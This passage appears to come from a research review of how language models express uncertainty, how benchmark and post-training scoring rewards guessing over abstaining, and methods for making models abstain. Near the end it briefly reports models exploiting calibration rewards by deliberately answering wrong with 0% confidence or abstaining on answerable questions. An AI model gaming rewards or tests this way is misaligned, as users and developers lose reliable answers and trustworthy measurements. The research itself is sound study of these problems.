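- **Hedging by correctness:** The models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.
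- **Discrimination:** The AUROC was 0.56.

The AUROC is low mainly because the models rarely hedged. On these figures, about 70% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer would tie, because either both answers contained a hedge or neither did. A hedge is therefore a fairly good sign that an answer is wrong, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

The models should have expressed more doubt when the subject was removed from a question. They asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of these cases and answered the rest. The error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones. The share of wrong answers that they hedged rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions named the subject they assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

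The paper lists several departures from the study's registered plan. Two raters divided most of the responses between them instead of both scoring everything. They had counted many requests for clarification as errors, so the researchers relabelled 247 responses. The raters agreed poorly when they first judged hedging. They agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring hedging again, but this is weaker evidence of reliable scoring than agreement at the first attempt. Their middle category, which counted as unhedged, included both plain statements and answers with words such as "likely", so the share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt must be somewhat below 75.3%. The researchers also dropped a planned test of whether the models would give the same answers again, so the study can't show how many of the unhedged errors the models would have repeated.

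### Whether the wording matches a model's own variability

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, had run a test of this kind on Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the wording of each answer with 20 further answers to the same question. For an answer that makes one claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

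Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that don't contradict the claim. If eight of the answers contradict a claim that the model stated flatly, decisiveness is 1, and confidence and faithfulness are both 0.6. Gemini Ultra, one of the tested models, judged both decisiveness and whether answers contradicted the claim, and its judgments agreed well with human ones.

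The final score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. None of them hedged, even when their answers to the same question differed. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped little in most cases. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set, and adding worked examples to the same instruction lowered it to 0.53. The models hedged more with these prompts, but often on answers they gave consistently.

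These models are now old, but *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) still describes the mismatch as affecting even strong models.

Faithfulness in this sense does not require truth. A model that flatly states the same wrong date 20 times gets a perfect score because the measure, like semantic entropy, can't detect errors that a model repeats consistently. It does detect when a model states an answer flatly even though its answers vary. A lack of knowledge doesn't excuse that failure, since sampling the model's own answers reveals the variation.

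### Tests of introspection

A model could state accurate confidence without access to its own internal states, by judging how hard a question is for models in general. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter criterion for introspection, that a model should report on its own state better than a different model with the same outside information.

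Evidence that models have special insight into themselves is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' token probabilities.

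*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, used a more direct method. The researchers added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude models gave accurate reports only some of the time. Because the researchers had added the pattern themselves, they could establish that it caused the report.

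Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might detect only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without changing its activations. Four models with published weights frequently reported tampering in this condition too, even when instructions explained the difference. The researchers could not run the test on Anthropic's own model. They also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that a simple classifier could predict the labels as well from the input text alone.

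*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since identified components that affect whether a model reports an altered state and where in the text it says the alteration occurred. This strengthens the evidence that internal changes can cause such reports. It doesn't settle the objection of Singh and colleagues, who also want evidence that a model represents its own state as a state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some value gets too large would be accurate without such a representation.

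The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues are more relevant to confidence, because they trace a real confidence rating to an assessment that the network computed earlier. They don't settle whether this counts as introspection in a strong sense. That matters less when deciding which answers to trust, because a rating that reliably tracks correctness is useful even if it comes from the difficulty of the question.

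### How readers take expressed confidence

Confidence stated in words helps only if readers can use it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Most had no expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, and they were not allowed to look up the trivia answers.

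When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for confidence computed from the models' token probabilities on the same questions. Much of the information in the token probabilities about the models' errors therefore didn't reach readers. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

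In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Each step down in certainty lowered readers' trust. Longer explanations raised trust but did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

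Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's token-based confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers selected these responses from existing data and did not test a chatbot that adjusts its wording. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also became no more accurate. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

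## Why post-training and benchmark scoring favour answering over abstaining

A model with a usable confidence signal still needs a rule for when to answer. The best rule depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. Most benchmarks, and much of post-training, treat the two as equally bad.

### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

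p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call this value the correctness threshold.

| Penalty L | Correctness threshold | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, answering has the higher expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. Setting t to L/(1 + L) gives the same threshold as a penalty of L for a wrong answer.

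Penalties of this kind are much older than language models. The SAT and GRE used to have them, and several Indian entrance exams have used them. On a question with five options, a quarter-point penalty puts the threshold at 0.2, the chance that a random guess is right, so blind guessing gains nothing on average.

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, L is zero, and so is the threshold. A model that guesses a random date for an unknown birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, while a model that abstains gains nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Their proof assumes that the grader would accept at least one real answer. If no answer is acceptable, guessing and abstaining both score zero. OpenAI notes in the preprint that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing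 still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring was on four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, were collections of existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Of the ten benchmarks used across the four leaderboards, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

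The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The survey is small and covers only headline scores, not everything the leaderboards measure. HELM also includes a bias test where the right answer to many questions is that the information given isn't enough to tell. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. But calibration error doesn't directly penalize hallucination, since a model that got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence in each would have a calibration error of zero.

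Abstaining also means something different on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, a model has to write a software patch that passes a set of tests, and on IFEval it has to write text that follows formatting instructions. A model can usually attempt these tasks without stating a false fact, so the incentive to guess matters less on them than on tests of knowledge.

### Two models on SimpleQA

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, one model can score higher on accuracy than another while making far more errors. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

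| Instruction | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| None | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than the newer model but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI published somewhat different figures from its GPT-5 system card, but they follow the same pattern. In those figures, the newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

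On the figures in the table, any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking and put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. At a penalty of 1 point, however, both models score below zero (−0.05 for GPT-5-mini and −0.56 for o4-mini), so a program that always abstained would beat them.

When GPT-5-mini was instructed to guess, its abstention rate fell by about 62 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Abstaining had therefore been sensible at every penalty in the first table except zero. Most of the abstentions also reflected the model's policy on when to answer, since adding one sentence was enough to remove them.

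### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which tell the model how a test scores errors and abstentions. Under a closed rubric, the questions don't include the scoring, so the model has to guess the penalty for an error. No single level of caution is best for every penalty, so a cautious model will score lower than a less cautious one on some tests and higher on others. With an open rubric, the same model can guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more when the penalty is high.

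In February 2026 they used SimpleQA to test whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With this method, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

They tried the closed rubric first, then added the scoring rule to every question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They expressed the penalties as credit for abstaining, for example 75% credit in place of a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 0 there is no reason to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers. Each table cell gives the average score per question, first without the second step and then with it.

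| | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The consistency check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for all four models. Subtracting the score at L = 1 from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For Grok 4, the check cut wrong answers from 47% to 15% but also cut right answers from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, despite the large drop in errors.

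With the open rubric, the two-answer method improved the score for every model at every penalty. But the gains at L = 0 are only 0.01 to 0.02, and they come from choosing between two answers instead of checking them for consistency. A developer could also choose between two answers under a closed rubric. The experiment shows that a system can do well at every penalty if it is told the penalty, but not that one fixed method of reducing hallucination always wins.

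Telling the models about the penalty raised all four scores at L = 1, even without the check. Grok 4 gained the most, going from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models didn't become cautious enough for higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

If A is the share of right answers and E the share of wrong ones, the score A − L × E is negative only when A/(A + E), the fraction of attempted answers that were right, is below L/(1 + L). So when the rubric made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, and at the 90% threshold, fewer than 90% were. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. They ran all the models at default settings and warn that the experiment is not a controlled comparison between them. SimpleQA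 also tests only short factual answers.

### How post-training changes calibration

Benchmarks don't train models directly, but post-training often scores responses in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This objective treats uncertainty very differently from the log loss used in pretraining.

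Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A with probability q and earns 1 point for each right answer, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

If answer A has a 70% chance of being right and the model chooses it with probability q, the expected reward for correct answers keeps rising until q reaches 1, whereas log loss is lowest at q = 0.7. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards the model for always choosing A, and its output probabilities stop reflecting the 30% chance of being wrong. The model gives more right answers, but it hasn't become more accurate about its own uncertainty.

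GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, which fits this argument. But the plots in OpenAI's 2023 report cover one old model on multiple-choice questions it had to answer, so they don't show whether training made it less willing to abstain.

Xie, Liu and Yao argue in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) that the common reinforcement-learning methods and direct preference optimization all sharpen probabilities in this way. Direct preference optimization trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, relative to its starting point, but its objective does not tie the resulting probabilities to how often answers are right.

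They tested the argument by training Qwen3-4B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning, in three ways on seven tasks. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels, or from the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. Supervised training on correct examples cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Further reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization made confidence less reliable. The supervised examples covered the same seven tasks and the self-judgments, so the improvement may not carry over to other questions. Not every model was poorly calibrated without this additional training. GLM-4 9B, one of five models tested without it, had calibration errors between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks.

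Preference alignment may also favour confident text because people comparing two responses can't always check the facts, so they may choose the one that sounds more knowledgeable. Developers often train a reward model to predict these choices and then use its scores to train the assistant, which passes the preference on. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise readers' trust without helping them recognise errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports a similar bias in language models that act as judges, which favour longer responses even when these contain errors and sometimes accept fluent hallucinations as correct. Its review also says that reward models penalise abstention.

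Xie and colleagues cite a 2023 study as showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes systematic overconfidence. OpenAI's preprint cites evidence that the same training reduces some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) calls the training's overall effect on hallucination debated. The training could make a model overconfident and still reduce some of its false statements, because human raters can recognise a well-known conspiracy theory and mark it down but are much less likely to notice a wrong birthday.

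Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is more directly linked to abstention. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, training uses the same scoring as an accuracy benchmark. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models often abstain far less after such training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, attempted many more questions than DeepSeek-V3. R1 had a lower calibration error than V3 on the questions both attempted, but its accuracy was modest on those that only it attempted. The drop in abstention is what the incentive account predicts, but comparing two finished models can't isolate the effect of the reward.

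### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A single calibration figure can hide where in a response the confidence is useful. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from one assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained three versions on the same collection of mathematics problems:

- The supervised version learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model.
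- The reinforcement-learning version earned a reward when its final answer was right.
- The distilled version wrote its own solutions, and the larger model supplied target probabilities for every token.

Their confidence signal measures how strongly the model favours its top candidate for the next token over the other leading candidates. They first recorded it before the model wrote any reasoning and tested whether it predicted that the model's most common answer would be right. They then averaged it over whole solutions and used it to choose which solutions to count in a vote on the final answer. The table gives averages over four sets of problems.

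| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distilled | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning predicted success worse than chance, because it tended to be higher on problems the model then failed. But once the model had committed to a line of reasoning, its confidence clearly separated right solutions from wrong ones. Restricting the vote to the solutions in which the model was most confident raised accuracy by 5.4 points for this version and lowered it for the other two trained versions. In the distilled model, confidence was informative early on but misleading later, when it became higher for wrong solutions than for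 right ones.

The signal from the supervised version was the most useful for stopping bad solutions early during reasoning. On one set of competition problems, abandoning low-confidence solutions cut the token budget to 30% and raised the average accuracy of the remaining solutions from 18.8% to 26.9%.

The low AUROC before reasoning doesn't prove that reinforcement learning erased the model's knowledge of its limits. The signal at that point concerns the first token of a long solution, which may depend more on the usual opening phrase than on whether the model can solve the problem. The study also covers only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model, and none of the versions had the option to abstain. The study is good evidence that post-training changes where confidence is informative, but not that reinforcement learning always makes confidence worse.

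### Whether incentives are the main cause

The SimpleQA results support the claim by Kalai and colleagues that hallucinations survive post-training because scoring rewards guesses, but they don't show how much of the problem that reward explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes without separating them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model would be about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but an honest response would look different.

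A more radical objection is that changing incentives leaves the underlying cause of hallucination in place. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination is built into the transformer, the network design behind current language models, because it produces coherent continuations whether or not they are true. On this view, only an external system that checks claims can eliminate hallucination. The paper reports that a base model keeps hallucinating when the incentives are removed. Kalai and colleagues would expect that result too, since they blame scoring only for what happens after the base model is trained. The structural view has a harder time explaining GPT-5-mini, which gave wrong answers to 21% of questions under one prompt and 77% under another. Incentives and instructions can evidently change the error rate a lot within one architecture, though they haven't eliminated errors.

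Some errors would remain however answers were scored. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists other possible causes, including noisy, outdated and contradictory training data and models' tendency to rely on whether they have seen a claim before instead of on the text they are given. A model that has learned a false claim may be confident in it, and a penalty for wrong answers only discourages answers about which the model is uncertain. The errors that Tan and colleagues found models repeating in every sample are a likely example.

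The incentive account is weakest where it connects leaderboards to the models that companies release. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and the released models suggest that the pressure isn't decisive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than o4-mini's. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions under the closed rubric, while Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1%. All these companies face the same leaderboards, so their training choices must account for much of the difference.

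### Whether new scoring would change deployed models

Changing the reward in training changes how models behave. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a hallucination, and finds that reward structure can determine whether the model learns to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. A new benchmark would affect models less directly, because it has an effect only if developers train models to score well on it or select models by their scores.

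A reward can also reduce hallucination without giving partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward based on retrieved evidence, and reports a 43% relative reduction in hallucination in long texts written by Qwen3-4B. The problem with accuracy scoring is therefore that it gives an abstention the same grade as a false answer, not that it has only two grades.

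There are some signs that companies are changing how they evaluate models. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking rules out scoring abstentions as errors but doesn't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. The right size depends on how the model is used, since a made-up expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

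Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with open rubrics, which is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess whenever a prompt doesn't mention one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier work that took the opposite approach, in which developers train with a fixed penalty. That gives the model a default for ordinary conversations, but the same default applies to a pub quiz question and a question about a drug dose. Developers would probably need both approaches, with closed-rubric tests to check that the default suits questions where the user doesn't mention the stakes.

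A new scoring rule can also create new ways to score well without being useful. Calibration rewards are especially vulnerable, because a model that deliberately answers wrong and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models exploiting some rewards in this way, often by abstaining on questions that had a real reference answer. Scores that penalize errors are safer in one respect, since a model that always abstains gets exactly zero and can't be mistaken for a knowledgeable one. But at a penalty of 3, all four models in the open-rubric experiment scored below zero, so a ranking by score alone would put a program that answers nothing above them.

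## Methods that make models abstain

Users can write prompts that counter the incentive to guess, operators can filter answers before showing them, and developers can reward abstention in training. All three can reduce the number of wrong answers, but a program that always says "I don't know" also makes no errors. Withholding the wrong answers while keeping the right ones is harder.

### Instructions that state the stakes

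The simplest instruction tells a model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and its effect varies widely between models. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models with PopQA, a set of factual questions that covers many obscure subjects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

Their own prompt, I-CALM, has three parts. It asks for a confidence with each answer, it announces a payoff of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and it lists five principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. After every abstention, the researchers also made the model give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. From this they calculated

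informedness = share of wrong answers withheld + share of right answers shown − 1

A value of 1 means the model withheld every wrong answer and showed every right one, while 0 means its abstentions were unrelated to correctness. The table compares I-CALM with a plain cut-off on stated confidence, set so that both methods showed the same number of answers.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong among answers shown: cut-off | Wrong among answers shown: I-CALM | Informedness: cut-off | Informedness: I-CALM |
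|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved informedness by 28.7% on average. Almost all of that gain came from Llama, the oldest of the three models, which rose by 78%, while one of the others rose by 16% and the other fell by 8%. The models also answered too often under the scoring rule in the prompt. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be right, but even Gemini was right on only 68% of the questions it answered, so all three would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

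When the researchers removed the payoffs from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and more of its answers were wrong. When they removed the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and withheld many right answers. Informedness fell in both cases, and also when they removed the principles.

The size of the payoffs mattered much less than it should have. When Zong and colleagues raised the reward for a right answer to 100 points, answering had a better expected score than abstaining at any confidence above about 1%. When they raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points instead, that threshold was about 99%. Yet the share of shown answers that were wrong was 44.5% with the higher reward and 42.5% with the higher penalty. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a larger effect, cutting the share of wrong answers from 41.8% to 28.5%. But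 at that setting abstaining scored more than even a right answer, and GPT-5 mini still showed 68% of the answers it would have got right.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow a stated threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of post-training. The prompts used the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric experiment, with different thresholds. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

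| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra "I abstain" line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase abstention in either format. Other wording changes also had large effects. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Without the "I abstain" line, the models were also inconsistent on an average of 13.5% of questions, for example abstaining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one. A model that applied the rule to a fixed estimate of its chance of being correct would not show this inconsistency.

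A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Moon therefore told the models how likely their answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3 14B, one of eight further models, reached 0.46, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often it abstained on ordinary questions.

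These results cover open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention may matter more than the size of the reward. That would fit the I-CALM results, and it means that if a model abstains more after a change of prompt, this is weak evidence that it is weighing the stakes.

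### A filter around a fixed model

Software can apply the threshold instead. A filter computes a confidence score for each answer and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the score is below a cut-off. Conformal abstention is a way to choose the cut-off so that a mathematical guarantee limits the errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) scores an answer by its agreement with the model's other answers to the same question, and the model itself judges how similar they are. The cut-off comes from conformal risk control, a general method that works as follows:

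1. **Score.** The operator puts n questions with known answers to the model, and records the confidence score of each answer and whether it is right.
2. **Count.** For each possible cut-off, the operator counts the wrong answers that would get through.
3. **Choose.** The operator takes the lowest cut-off at which (wrong answers let through + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no higher than the target error rate.
4. **Apply.** The filter uses this cut-off for new questions.

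With 999 test questions and a target of 5%, the filter may let through up to 49 wrong answers. The calculation adds one more error in case the next question is also answered wrongly, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 questions, or 5%.

The guarantee is that the system has at most a 5% chance of answering the next question wrongly. This rate is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so more than 5% of the answers it gives could be wrong. If it answers only 10% of questions, half of those answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

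Users usually care more about the answers they see. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore derive a bound for answered questions only. The operator first decides what share of questions the system should answer, and sets the cut-off at the matching point in the list of scores. The chance that a shown answer is right is then at least

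share of right answers that pass × overall accuracy ÷ share of questions answered

Each share includes a small correction for the size of the sample. Suppose the operator has 999 test questions and wants the system to answer half of all questions. If the model gets 600 right, and 420 of those answers pass the cut-off, the bound is (420/601) × (600/999) ÷ 0.501, or about 84%.

This bound is less strict than it looks because it treats the model's accuracy on the test questions as its true accuracy. With only 100 test questions, a model with a true accuracy of 60% could easily get 55 or 65 right, which would move the bound by several points. A safer rule puts an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answers shown, and Zong and colleagues derive such a rule for stated confidence. For example, if 10 of the 200 answers above a cut-off are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the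 upper 95% limit is about 8%. An operator who needs an error rate below 5% would have to raise the cut-off.

All these guarantees hold only if new questions are exchangeable with the test questions, meaning that nothing about their order or origin sets them apart. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) also requires the test questions and answers to come from the true distribution. A filter set on last year's trivia has no guarantee for this year's medical questions. Replacing the model also voids the guarantee, since the new model may score its answers differently. Mistakes in judging which test answers are right also affect the cut-off.

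Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. A system with an overall error rate of 5% could be wrong on 1% of geography questions and 20% of questions about drugs. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a random one, but with a poor score, the filter must withhold most of the right answers along with the wrong ones.

Better scores therefore improve coverage. The 2024 method kept errors within the bound on several datasets. On a dataset with long answers, it abstained much less than filters based on token probabilities, but on short trivia answers the two did about equally well. Xu and colleagues adjust the model's confidence by measuring how strongly the MLPs change the activations while the model processes a question. They expect larger changes when the model draws on stored knowledge. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers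 that passed their filter were right.

A filter calibrated on one kind of question can work badly on another, as Moon's results show. A filter based on P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is true, worked well at a 50% threshold when Moon calibrated and tested it on the same kind of questions. The model answered 46% of them and got 71% of those right. But when Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and used it on the more obscure PopQA questions at a 75% threshold, it scored worse than always abstaining. When Moon calibrated it on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, it was too cautious. The filter had no conformal guarantee, but a conformal cut-off would be exposed to the same change in questions.

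### Training on examples of "I don't know"

A filter needs an extra scoring step for every answer, so developers have also tried to teach the model itself when to abstain. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method, uses ordinary supervised training. As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, the developer finds the questions that the model can't answer correctly, then trains it to respond to them with "I don't know" or a similar phrase. R-Tuning made LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters more accurate on the questions they answered.

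Later tests showed that this training can make models abstain far too often. *TruthRL* used a version of R-Tuning as a baseline, labelling a question "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. On four sets of factual questions, without access to documents, the training cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%. But it also cut right answers by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

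The effect on mathematics was worse. After training on factual questions, the R-Tuning model answered "I don't know" to 91.3% of grade-school word problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Supervised training on the same factual questions without the "I don't know" labels also cut accuracy, to 16.3%, probably because it taught the model to give short answers without reasoning. The model trained without the labels answered most of the problems incorrectly, which is worse than abstaining.

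### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another option is to reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right, and leave the decision about showing the answer to the user or a filter. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about the problem, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

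reward = R − (c − R)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (p − c)²

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, as with the Brier score alone, because this makes the last term zero. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.49 at a stated confidence of 70%, 0.45 at 50% and 0.40 at 100%. When the model states its true chance, p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

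RLCR's reward for correctness removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Such an answer earns 0, less than the expected reward for an honest attempt with some chance of success. The incentive would return if log loss replaced the Brier score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted reward avoids this problem for scoring rules with bounded penalties, such as the Brier score.

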